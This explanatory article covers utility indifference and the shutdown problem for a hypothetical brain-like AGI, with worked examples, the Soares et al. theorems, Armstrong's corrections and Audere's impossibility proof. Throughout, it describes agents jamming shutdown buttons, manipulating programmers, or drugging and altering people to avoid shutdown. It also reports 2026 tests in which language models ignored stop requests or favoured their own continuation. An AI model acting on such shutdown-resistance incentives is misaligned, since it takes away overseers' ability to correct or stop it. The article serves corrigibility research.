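# Utility indifference and shutdown-button reward corrections in a brain-like reward module

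## The shutdown problem and the idea of an editable reward module

Utility indifference is a proposed way to build an AI agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. When humans press the agent's shutdown button, the agent's score for that course of events rises by a compensating amount, chosen so that the agent values futures with and without a press equally. It therefore has no reason to interfere with the button. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, devised the technique and co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that first framed the shutdown problem.

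The technique assumes that designers write down what the agent should maximise. A brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical general AI built on the learning principles that some researchers attribute to the human brain. Its designers would instead write code that computes reward, a training signal that would shape a much larger learned part of the system. No published work appears to have worked out in detail whether the compensating term would still work in such a system.

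### Utility, reward and value

A utility function is a rule that scores whole courses of events. An agent with a utility function compares its options by expected utility. For each option, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. For example, a warehouse robot's utility function might count the parcels on the shelves at closing time. Raising that count would then be the robot's only goal.

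Reward is a number that code issues from moment to moment to change the agent. Suppose the designers cannot write the parcel count into the robot's planning. Instead, they write code that issues one point whenever a scanner registers a parcel on a shelf, and a learning algorithm strengthens whatever led to the points. After some months the robot shelves parcels, but its goal might be full shelves, the scanner's beep, or the foreman's approval. The reward code alone does not determine which.

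A robot trained like this also learns to predict how much reward a situation or plan will bring. This prediction is called a value estimate, and the component that produces it is called the critic. When the robot has a parcel in its gripper, the critic's estimate has already gone up, even though the robot has not yet earned the point.

In a system that learns its goals, the reward and the goal can differ, so editing the reward code does not necessarily change the agent's goals. The two are easy to confuse because the same formula can serve as both in simple textbook cases.

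### Why a parcel-counting robot would jam its own button

A shutdown button here means any signal humans use to order the agent to stop, and pressing it means sending that signal. Suppose the robot with the parcel-counting utility function will shelve 100 parcels if it runs all day and 50 if someone stops it at noon, and it estimates a 40% chance of a noon press. If it leaves the button alone, it expects to shelve 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 parcels. It could also spend part of the morning jamming the button's receiver, which would leave time to shelve 5 fewer parcels but make a stop impossible. The robot jams the receiver because it would then shelve 95 parcels.

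The utility function doesn't mention survival, but the robot stays on because it can't shelve parcels when it is off. Soares and colleagues hold that almost any utility function gives a similar reason to avoid shutdown. Giving the robot more information does not remove that reason. If it learns that the supervisor wants to stop it because it has been stacking parcels in front of a fire exit, its score still counts parcels. It now knows that the designers meant something else, and it has a reason to hide the stacks.

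Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix of penalizing the agent for jamming the button, because the penalty gives it a reason to search for other ways to prevent the button from triggering a shutdown, ones the designers' definition of jamming doesn't cover. They would not want the agent to run such a search even if they expected the search to fail.

Another patch gives the robot a fixed reward for switching off once someone presses the button, after which parcels stop counting. Soares and colleagues prove that if this reward is low enough, the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press, and if it is high enough, the agent will give up some to bring one about. A reward of 95 happens to work on the ordinary day above, since leaving the button alone is then worth 98 parcels (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 95), while jamming it or provoking a press is worth 95. On a slow day with only 60 parcels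 to shelve, leaving the button alone is worth 74 and a certain press is worth 95, so the robot tries to get itself stopped. If it cannot reach the button, it may do some damage so that a human will press it. On a busy day with 200 parcels, leaving the button alone is worth 158 and jamming it is worth 195, so the robot jams the receiver again. Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that tracks what the agent could have expected without a press.

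### The five requirements

In the formal model of Soares and colleagues the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a task utility, written U_N, which is their first attempt at stating their goals and may well be flawed. They also have a shutdown utility, U_S, which favours switching off. The problem is to combine these into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

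1. If someone presses the button, U favours shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U favours building subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. (A subagent is another system that the agent builds or directs.)
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

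The fifth requirement rules out trivial solutions such as a robot that does nothing. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five, and they conceded that the model takes U_S as given, although defining a safe shutdown is itself difficult. They studied the button as a small case of a wider property, corrigibility, and did not plan to install literal buttons. A corrigible agent accepts, and ideally assists, human attempts to correct it or shut it down. Their definition also includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures, which none of the five requirements covers. The first requirement is easy to meet with a simple program but harder with an agent capable enough to think of disabling its shutdown code, talking the programmers out of shutting it down, or building a helper that has no button.

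### How serious the problem is

The robot resists shutdown because it cares only about parcels. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks much of the alarm about shutdown depends on assumptions of that kind. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers the narrower task of designing a competent agent that will stop on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and asks whether the usual arguments show this to be difficult. The informal argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals favour the same means, such as staying switched on. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals. Even if staying on would help with one of them, the agent might still accept shutdown if it also gives weight to what people want. Anyone who predicts resistance therefore needs to describe the agent's whole set of goals and their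 weights. The catastrophic case requires an even stronger account, since a catastrophe would also ruin many of the things an agent might be trying to do.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the formal results. In 2024, Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved under six assumptions that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects with a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad adds a step in which a human first asks the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, so the agent may now expect a better outcome from shutting down. An agent that cares about respecting people will also care whether it obeyed. His example is a dog on a walk that would rather keep something disgusting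 in its mouth but drops it when told.

Thorstad is more critical of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. It assumes that after training, every reward function that fits the training situations is equally likely, so the agent's behaviour in a new situation is close to random. Thorstad says that leading models do not generalise like that, and that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

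These are good objections, and they are strongest where there is independent reason to think that the agent cares about people. The 2015 paper gives an example that counts against them. Designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, leave it uncertain about what that satisfaction is, and plan to voice their displeasure if it misbehaves. The agent finds that drugs produce the satisfaction and resists anyone who tries to stop it handing them out. The question is even more open for a brain-like AGI, because whether it cared about people at all would depend on its reward code and training. Thorstad has shown that the robot's behaviour does not automatically generalise to every capable agent, but he has not shown that a brain-like AGI would resemble the dog.

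Thorstad also warns that solutions can reduce performance. He discusses a method that trains agents to be neutral between short and long runs. In a small grid world where an agent can lengthen its run to collect more coins, agents trained this way pass up the extra coins about half the time, however many there are. Performance given up for safety is called a safety tax, and the fifth requirement is in effect that this tax stay low.

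Tests of language models in 2026 gave mixed results. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of AI agents at work on software tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded each model's response. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50 tasks from each of three collections, six kinds of request and ten insertion points, and the models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 1.4% of tests on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The highest overall rate for any model on a single collection was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. In a smaller run on Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature check, Qwen's rate was 47.5% and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%, so doubt about who was asking probably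 explains part of the apparent resistance, but not all of it. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had verified the signature, and some models wrote that the task came first. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to recommend whether to replace a deployed system with a slightly better one, putting each model once in the role of the deployed system and once in that of its replacement. Most of the models contradicted themselves in their own favour in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%. A biased recommendation is much less serious than sabotage, and Biyani and colleagues point out that their own test would score an agent as fully compliant even if it manipulated its operator into never sending the request. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study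 of how to govern AI agents, cites a benchmark of realistic and benign scenarios in which resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent misaligned motives, at roughly 16%, and notes that nobody has base rates from real use.

### A brain in two parts

How much of this evidence applies to a brain-like AGI depends on what such a system would be. The most developed account comes from a series of posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, first published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch".

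According to Byrnes, more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. Its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and they become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. This differs from the old idea of the blank slate because, as Byrnes stresses in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the genome supplies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, much as an engineer specifies a neural network before filling it with random weights.

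Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. He compares its contents to "business logic", the part of a company's software that sets out specific rules for specific cases. One rule is roughly that when an animal is undernourished, the subsystem should make it feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility and growth. He thinks rules like this also explain how similar learning machinery can produce both humans and squirrels. For example, the human brainstem might issue reward for high social status and the squirrel's for burying nuts in autumn, though he calls this example oversimplified.

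The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what the rest of the brain has learned. For example, a mouse has an inborn circuit that makes it run when a dark shape expands overhead. According to Byrnes, that circuit cannot rely on the visual cortex, because the genome cannot identify in advance which neurons there will come to represent such a shape, so the brainstem has a simple visual system of its own. The genome also cannot identify the neurons that will represent debt, popularity or soy sauce, which are concepts that only the learned part contains. A goal like getting out of debt therefore comes from a long interaction between inborn drives and learned content, rather than being written into the inborn code.

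In an AGI on this pattern, programmers would write the reward module, the counterpart of the Steering Subsystem. The learned part, which includes the world model, desires and critic, would be the counterpart of the Learning Subsystem. In the announcement *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes likens the safety-relevant aspects of the design to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In this family of algorithms, a learned model of the world supports planning, an actor selects what to do, and a critic judges how promising it is. His critic estimates several quantities, including overall reward.

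The division into two parts is a hypothesis rather than established neuroscience, and Byrnes says he is unsure whether it counts as mainstream. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he names the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter. His list of probable opponents includes the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, who think that the cortex contains evolved modules.

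Newborns' behaviour has not settled the dispute. Anything useful they do without learning would have to come from the Steering Subsystem, but researchers still disagree about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. In an essay on Byrnes's work for the magazine Asterisk, a sympathetic researcher, who had proposed in 2016 that evolution probably built many specialised training signals into the brain, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The researcher also cites a 2023 study in mice that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect them if the brain had elaborate inborn rules.

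The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on utility indifference, because engineers could build a system with separate reward code and a large learned part even if the human cortex turned out to be full of inborn modules. The neuroscience matters more for whether AGI will take this form, and nobody has built an AGI of this form. Byrnes expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, but is unsure about both ends of that range.

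### A slot in the source code

Utility indifference requires a function that designers can open and edit, which a language model doesn't have. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and no line of its code specifies its goal. Companies do use reward code to train language models, but that code is normally no longer in use by the time the model reaches users, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning as it ran. Byrnes also warns against applying conclusions about one kind of system to the other. He attributes language models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitation of human text, and thinks this imitation also makes them fairly obedient. A system that learned mainly from reward would lack that source of obedience.

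A brain-like AGI would have what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot" in its source code, where programmers could put whatever they liked. He expects the wrong code to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and says nobody yet knows the right code. He agrees with Thorstad that resistance to shutdown is not inevitable, because instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially the distant future. But he expects any AGI that gets much done to have some such preferences, and he expects developers who avoid them to lose out to developers who do not.

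Byrnes sorts the possible contents of the slot into three groups: things that general intelligence needs, such as curiosity early in training; the rest of the human inheritance, such as the social instincts; and anything else a programmer might think of. A shutdown correction would belong in the third group, along with his example of a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, which he says no one knows how to implement. The correction looks easier to implement than that drive in one respect. Designers can wire the signal from a button press straight into the reward module, as taste signals are wired into the brainstem, so the module would not need a learned concept to detect the press. But it could not detect a plan to jam the button this way, because the plan would exist only in the learned part.

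However, the slot holds reward code, while Armstrong's correction edits a utility function. The correction also requires the value of the future in which nobody pressed the button. In a brain-like AGI, that value would most naturally come from the critic, which the designers did not write.

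## How utility indifference works when designers write the utility function

An agent with a hand-written utility function can calculate the value of a future in which the button is not pressed from that function and its own probabilities, so it does not need a critic to learn that value. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, used this to make an agent indifferent to one particular event. In his scenario, nobody fully understands an AI's motives, and a guard is ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI that wanted to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. Indifference would leave the detonator working, but would not stop the AI from defecting.

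Designers could try to set the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection by hand. They would need to know how much utility the AI's function gives to defection. Armstrong points out that designers who knew this would want to cut that number to zero or minus infinity straight away. His method lets designers edit a utility function they do not understand.

### Worlds with the same past

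In Armstrong's paper, a world is a complete course of events, and the utility function u gives each world a score. X is an event with two possible outcomes, 1 and 0. Here, 1 means that someone presses the shutdown button and 0 means that nobody does. Two worlds belong to the same group, E, if their histories are identical up to X. E1 contains the worlds in E where someone presses the button, and E0 contains the rest. U(E1) is the average utility of the worlds in E1, weighted by their probabilities, and U(E0) is the same average for E0.

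The agent then receives a new utility function, v. For worlds in E0, v is the same as u. For worlds in E1,

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

On a morning when a full lorry has arrived, the parcel-counting robot shelves 200 parcels on average if nobody presses the button and 100 if somebody does, so the correction adds 100 points to every world in that group where the button is pressed. On a quiet morning the averages might be 60 and 30, so the correction adds 30. Worlds in the same group where the button is pressed keep their order because they all gain the same amount. If the robot shelves 110 parcels before the stop on the busy morning, instead of the average 100, it scores 210 instead of 200.

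The probability of a press, p, now drops out of the robot's calculations. Within any group, it expects

p × [U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0)] + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0).

New information does not make p relevant again. Anything the agent learns before X is part of the history shared by all worlds in a group, so each piece of evidence either leaves the whole group possible or rules out the whole group. Armstrong concludes that the agent makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p.

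Sorting every possible world into groups is more than humans could manage. The AI would be better at it, but Armstrong considers it dangerous to give it the job, especially while it is also improving itself. But he says the agent can start with coarse groups and refine them later without making its earlier calculations wrong, and people who have only a rough version of u can check that the two halves of any set of groups are equal on average. His proof assumes that X has the same probability in every group, which is one reason he recommends a quantum measurement for X. A button that people control does not meet this condition, because they are more likely to press it when things are going badly.

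### The correction f

Soares and colleagues put the idea into their model of the shutdown problem. If nobody presses the button, their combined utility function U equals the task utility U_N. If somebody does, U equals the shutdown utility U_S plus a correction f, which depends on a1, the agent's action before the programmers press the button or leave it alone:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

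The first term is the task utility that the agent expects if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. The formula adds this as a bonus to compensate the agent for everything it loses through a press. The second term is the shutdown utility that the agent expects if it takes a1 and somebody presses the button. The formula subtracts this as a penalty so that the agent does not gain from a press.

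Suppose completing the task is worth 100 points of utility to the agent, shutting down on command is worth 1, and the chance of a press is 0.3. The agent can block the button, which lowers its utility by 2. Without a correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3 and blocking it is worth 98, so the agent blocks it. The correction adds f = 100 − 1 = 99 when the button is pressed, so a press is worth 1 + 99 = 100 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100. Blocking is still worth 98, so the agent leaves the button alone. It would do so even if blocking lowered its utility by only a thousandth of a point.

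Both terms are necessary. If the agent received the bonus of 100 without the penalty, a press would be worth 101 and leaving the button alone would be worth 100.3, so the agent could gain 0.7 by making sure that somebody pressed it. The correction also has to depend on a1, so that the agent cannot use it to recover what it loses by blocking the button. Suppose the agent loses 2 by blocking, and blocking leaves a 1% chance of a press. Then f is 98 − 1 = 97, and a press is worth 98 to the agent, the same as no press.

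With the same numbers, a fixed reward for a press has to fall within a narrow range. Let c be the total value of a press. The agent gains by blocking the button when 70 + 0.3c is less than 98, which means c is below about 93.3. If it can make a press certain, it gains by doing so when c is above 100. Any value between these limits would work here, but the range is this wide only because blocking lowers the agent's utility by 2. If blocking lowered it by 0.1, the lower limit would rise to about 99.7. Soares and colleagues note that as manipulation gets easier, a fixed reward has to come closer to the value of the unpressed future.

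The value of f is the same whatever the agent does after the press. Adding 99 to every option does not change which one is best, so after a press the agent chooses as if U_S were its only utility function. This is the paper's Theorem 3, and it means that the agent shuts down. It also means that one can work out the agent's behaviour after a press from U_S alone and then calculate f. The definition of f is therefore not circular, even though it uses the value of a future, which depends on what the agent will do in it, which depends on U, which contains f.

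Theorem 4 covers the choice of the first action, a1. After a press, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). The U_S terms cancel, leaving E[U_N | no press; a1], which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses. The overall value of a1 is therefore E[U_N | no press; a1], whatever the chance of a press, so the agent won't give up any task utility to change that chance or to keep the button working.

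Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Until the agent finds out whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the task utility and believes that nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent carries on in the same way. This satisfies the requirement that the agent otherwise maximise U_N, and it also causes the method's odd behaviour.

### When prospects change

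If nothing updates the correction, it goes wrong just as the fixed reward did on slow and busy days. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent at first but then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

In the example above, suppose that f stays at 99 while a windfall raises the value of the task to 300. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 = 240, and blocking is worth 298. Updating f to 299 would again make a press worth as much as no press.

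An agent that acts and observes many times therefore needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history, which is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Soares and colleagues mention this in a footnote and leave it out of their model, in which the agent makes only one observation. In practice, as long as the agent runs, something has to keep re-estimating the value of carrying on.

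### The general form

Shutdown is one case of the general problem of changing what an agent maximises without giving it a reason to resist or hasten the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that should maximise a reward function R up to some time and a different one, R′, afterwards. These reward functions score complete histories, and the agent knows them and plans to maximise them, so they function as utility functions rather than training signals.

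Just after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h).

Here h is the history up to and including the first observation after the change. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect from the old reward if it kept pursuing that reward from then on. V(R′, π, h) is what it expects from the new reward under the policy π it will actually follow. The correction is the value of the old reward minus the value of the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the change, without preparing for R′, and acts optimally for R′ afterwards.

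Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the guests are old enough to drink, and judging this by appearance is right two times in three. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks for identification. A human also checks 1% of the guests at random, and the robot loses a point for each mistake the human finds. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses one for serving a guest who doesn't. If the robot just adds up these rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per guest on average. Going by appearance would earn about 0.5. The corrective reward, applied between the two jobs, subtracts the point that the robot expects to earn later from each guest with a wristband. Extra wristbands then earn it no points, so at the door it goes by appearance. At the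 bar, it still serves guests with wristbands because the deduction has already been made.

A short post called *Indifference and compensatory rewards* generalizes the rule. When humans change an agent's reward, its policy or both, they should give it a compensatory reward equal to the difference between its expected values before and after the change, as estimated by the agent itself. The formula also covers interruptions that override a learning agent's actions without changing its reward.

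To compute the correction, the agent has to estimate what it will get under the new reward and what it could have got under the old reward if it had carried on. The first may be fairly easy to predict for a shutdown. The second is harder because, once the button is pressed, neither the agent nor anyone else can observe what it would have got and check the estimate.

As Armstrong and O'Rourke stress, these estimates have to come from the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The correction has to match what the agent believes it will lose. In the earlier example, if the designers calculate f themselves and value the task at 100 while the agent expects 120, a press is worth 100 to the agent. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114 and blocking it is worth 118, so the agent blocks it, even if the designers are right and the agent is too optimistic.

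Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the corrective reward is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, to give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction. In the shutdown example, subtracting 99% of the shutdown utility would make a press worth 100.01. The drawback is that the agent would very slightly prefer to be shut down.

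### An agent that bets against its own shutdown

An agent that acts as if nobody will press its button has no motive to interfere with the button, but it also makes bad decisions about everything that depends on a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" and explain it with a coin. Someone who is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows the coin is fair will do the same if they will receive a fixed sum on heads regardless of their bets, because a lost bet costs them nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two behave identically as long as neither can influence the event.

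Under utility indifference, the agent's score after a press equals what it expects to score if nobody presses, rather than a fixed sum. The effect on bets is the same, because the correction cancels whatever the agent would lose from a press.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) describes such a bet. An agent's task utility is the number of paperclips that exist a year from now. It can bet on whether anyone will press its button, using a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days. A researcher will then have one paperclip made if there was no press, or a million destroyed if there was. With a 30% chance of a press, the agent would lose about 300,000 paperclips on average, yet it accepts, and it would accept even if a press were almost certain. It does so because it plans for a future without a press, which may well not happen.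 Accepting isn't a hidden form of resistance, since the bet has no effect on the button.

Many ordinary decisions are bets of the same kind as the sealed container, though most warehouse robots will never be offered one. For example, an agent that starts a week-long job that would do damage if interrupted halfway is betting that nobody will stop it. A utility-indifferent agent takes that bet whenever the finished job is worth slightly more than a safer alternative.

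### The coin and the arm

In Audere's bet, the agent cannot affect when the button is pressed. When it can, effective disbelief leads to a worse result, as Soares and colleagues show with another coin example. The agent's task utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

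If the agent watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10, which by Theorem 4 is the value of building the arm. The coin is still fair, but the agent has arranged to be shut down half the time and to receive 10 points in compensation each time.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Here the agent treats "nobody pressed the button" as news about the coin and arranges for the news to be good.

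The same arrangement makes reckless gambles attractive. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain 100 points and a ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning 1,000. The ticket is worth 1 point on average. If the agent also builds an arm that presses the button whenever the ticket loses, the ticket is worth 1,000 points given no press, so the agent gives up the certain 100 for it. An agent that cannot reach its button could get the same effect by committing to do damage after any bad luck, so that humans press the button.

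It also works in reverse. If an arm is already in place to press the button when the coin lands heads, then no press means tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises this to 5. Watchful programmers can have the same effect as the arm. Since the task utility may be flawed, an agent that scores extremely well on it may be doing something terrible, and the programmers would be right to shut it down then. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees this has an incentive to change the programmers so that they no longer react that way. The correction would thus create a reason to tamper with the programmers, although it was supposed to remove any reason to tamper with the button.

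### Setting the correction after the coin lands

Building the arm benefits the agent because f depends only on the agent's first action. Choosing to build the arm sets the correction based on the average future without a press, and the coin lands heads in all of those futures. If the agent instead calculates the correction after the coin lands, a press on tails is worth 0, because continuing without a press would also have been worth 0.

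| Option | Score on heads | Score on tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm, correction set before the coin lands | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build the arm, correction set after the coin lands | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row the arm is useless, and an agent would not build it if doing so used any resources. Armstrong's original grouping gives this result whenever the coin lands before the press, because heads and tails are then different histories and belong to different groups. The corrective reward of Armstrong and O'Rourke also depends on the full history. The 2015 formula puts heads and tails in the same group, which is harmless if the chance of a press is the same in both cases, but the arm makes that chance 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

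However, this repair does not work if the arm never fails. There are then no worlds in which the coin lands tails and nobody presses the button, so the average value of those worlds is zero divided by zero. Armstrong foresaw this problem in 2010 and gave it as another reason for making X a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent can never know in advance.

Designers could place such a measurement between the button and the shutdown code, so that a press shuts the agent down in, say, all but one case in a million and does nothing in the remaining case. The correction can then compare pressed worlds in which the shutdown succeeds with pressed worlds in which it fails. When the arm presses the button on tails, the rare failure leaves the agent with 0 points, so the correction makes a successful shutdown worth 0 too. This works even if the agent never sees the coin, because the history includes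 the press, which shows that the coin landed tails.

### Counterfactual repairs

With a measurement in that position, the agent goes from acting as if nobody will press the button to acting as if the button will fail when somebody does. Soares and colleagues had suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the news management, and left the details to later work. A counterfactual of this kind describes what would happen if something outside the usual chain of causes set the button to "not pressed", whereas a conditional, like the one in f, describes what the agent would infer on learning that nobody had pressed it. The agent learns nothing about a coin when an outside force holds the button up, so the arm has no value.

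*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* imitates such a counterfactual with a hidden mechanism. With equal and very small probabilities, the mechanism either keeps the button from going down, however hard anyone pushes, or pushes it down by itself. The utility function scores worlds with a blocked button by the task utility and worlds with an automatic press by the shutdown utility, and it gives zero to all the rest. The agent has no reason to push the button or guard it, because neither action changes whether the button goes down in the worlds that count.

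Designers can also choose how much weight each kind of rare world gets. If nearly all the weight goes to worlds where the button is blocked, the result is a variant of utility indifference, and the agent prepares only for carrying on. With equal weights, it prepares for both possibilities by gathering resources and putting off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is down. In this equal-weight version, called causal indifference, the agent no longer disbelieves that the button will be pressed, but it still ignores its own influence on whether that happens.

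One of the two problems in the title is that the agent makes bad bets. In the worlds that count, the button's position doesn't depend on what humans want or how hard they push. The agent therefore acts as if a supervisor reaching for the button doesn't make it any more likely to be pressed, and another agent with ordinary beliefs could repeatedly win bets against it.

The other problem is more dangerous. The counterfactual version fixes the news management, but it makes the agent care about how humans react to a broken button. Suppose humans would use bombs if they pushed the button and nothing happened. In the rare worlds where the button is blocked, this threatens the agent's task. The agent therefore prefers plans that stop humans from resorting to bombs, for instance by manipulating them psychologically, and it carries out these plans in the ordinary world too. Telling people not to use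 bombs when the button fails might help in theory, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic. The 2015 formula creates much less of this incentive because it is based on worlds in which nobody pressed the button, and in most of those, nobody wanted to.

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* tries to keep the grouping idea and improve the groups. Its author first considered conditioning on particular outcomes, such as the result of a lottery, but it was unclear which ones to use in general. The post instead sorts outcomes by their utility and tries to cancel the agent's influence separately at different levels. In the discussion, one participant objects that a causal counterfactual also lets an agent exploit improbable luck, and another replies that only the evidential version does. The reply is correct for the coin and the arm, since a coin remains fair when a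 hidden mechanism holds the button up.

### Why indifference conflicts with sensible betting

The agent still makes bad bets under all of these repairs. Even with a measurement behind the button, it would bet sensibly on whether a human will press, but it would accept any odds on whether the shutdown will go through. Audere proves that no formula can remove the problem entirely, because two reasonable-looking conditions on an agent that has some ordinary goal and should be indifferent to a press contradict each other.

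- *Sane pure bets:* if two actions lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one that does better by its goal on average.
- *Weak indifference:* if one action does better than another given a press, and also does better given no press, the agent prefers it.

The second condition expresses the idea that the agent won't accept a loss to change the probability of a press. An agent that violates it sometimes picks an action that is worse whether or not the button is pressed, and all it can gain is a different probability of a press.

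Audere's proof uses a war between two countries and a courier who carries bets and persuades kings to surrender. A commenter suggested translating this into shutdown terms. An agent can behave alarmingly, after which a press of the shutdown button is 90% likely, or reassuringly, after which it is 10% likely. It can also prepare its work for continuing or for stopping. It receives a small penalty of 0.1 if it behaves alarmingly and prepares to stop, or behaves reassuringly and prepares to continue.

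| Behaviour and preparation | Value if no press | Value if press | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, prepared to carry on | 1.0 | 0.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Alarming, prepared to stop | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, prepared to stop | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, prepared to carry on | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

An alarming agent should prepare to stop, because its preparation doesn't change the chance of a press and 0.8 is more than 0.1. By weak indifference, being reassuring and prepared to stop is better still, since it scores 0.1 more whether or not there is a press. But a reassuring agent should prepare to carry on, again because 0.8 is more than 0.1. Being alarming and prepared to carry on scores 0.1 more than that in both cases, but this is the option that the agent rejected at the start. Its preferences form a cycle, so it has no best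 option. Audere shows that one can build a similar case for any goal that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

A utility-indifferent agent escapes the circle by violating the betting condition. By Theorem 4, it considers only the column for no press, where the highest value is 1.0. It therefore behaves alarmingly and prepares to carry on, even though somebody will probably press the button. That choice is worth 0.1, and another available choice was worth 0.8.

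A milder indifference condition does not help. It would require only that the agent be indifferent between two actions that have the same value given a press and the same value given no press. Audere shows that this condition, together with sane pure bets and consistent preferences, implies weak indifference, so the same circle returns.

The proof applies to methods that are supposed to satisfy both conditions in every situation, so it does not rule out solving the shutdown problem. Audere suggests looking for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways. A project might tolerate a robot that plans poorly for its own shutdown if the possible loss has a known limit. Utility indifference does not limit the loss, since the agent accepts a million-to-one bet as readily as an even one. Designers would have to limit it in some other way, for example by restricting which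 commitments the agent can make.

It is also doubtful whether designers should want the betting condition. The same commenter imagines an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence through medicine. It could run careful studies and scale them up with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that makes people more intelligent but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a button press is close to zero either way and the virus works faster, the betting condition requires the AI to release the virus. The commenter instead proposes an agent that adds together two counterfactual values, one for each position of the button, using weights the designers choose in advance. No single utility function seems to describe such an agent, a drawback the commenter accepts. Nobody in the discussion proves that the agent would keep this design if it could modify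 itself.

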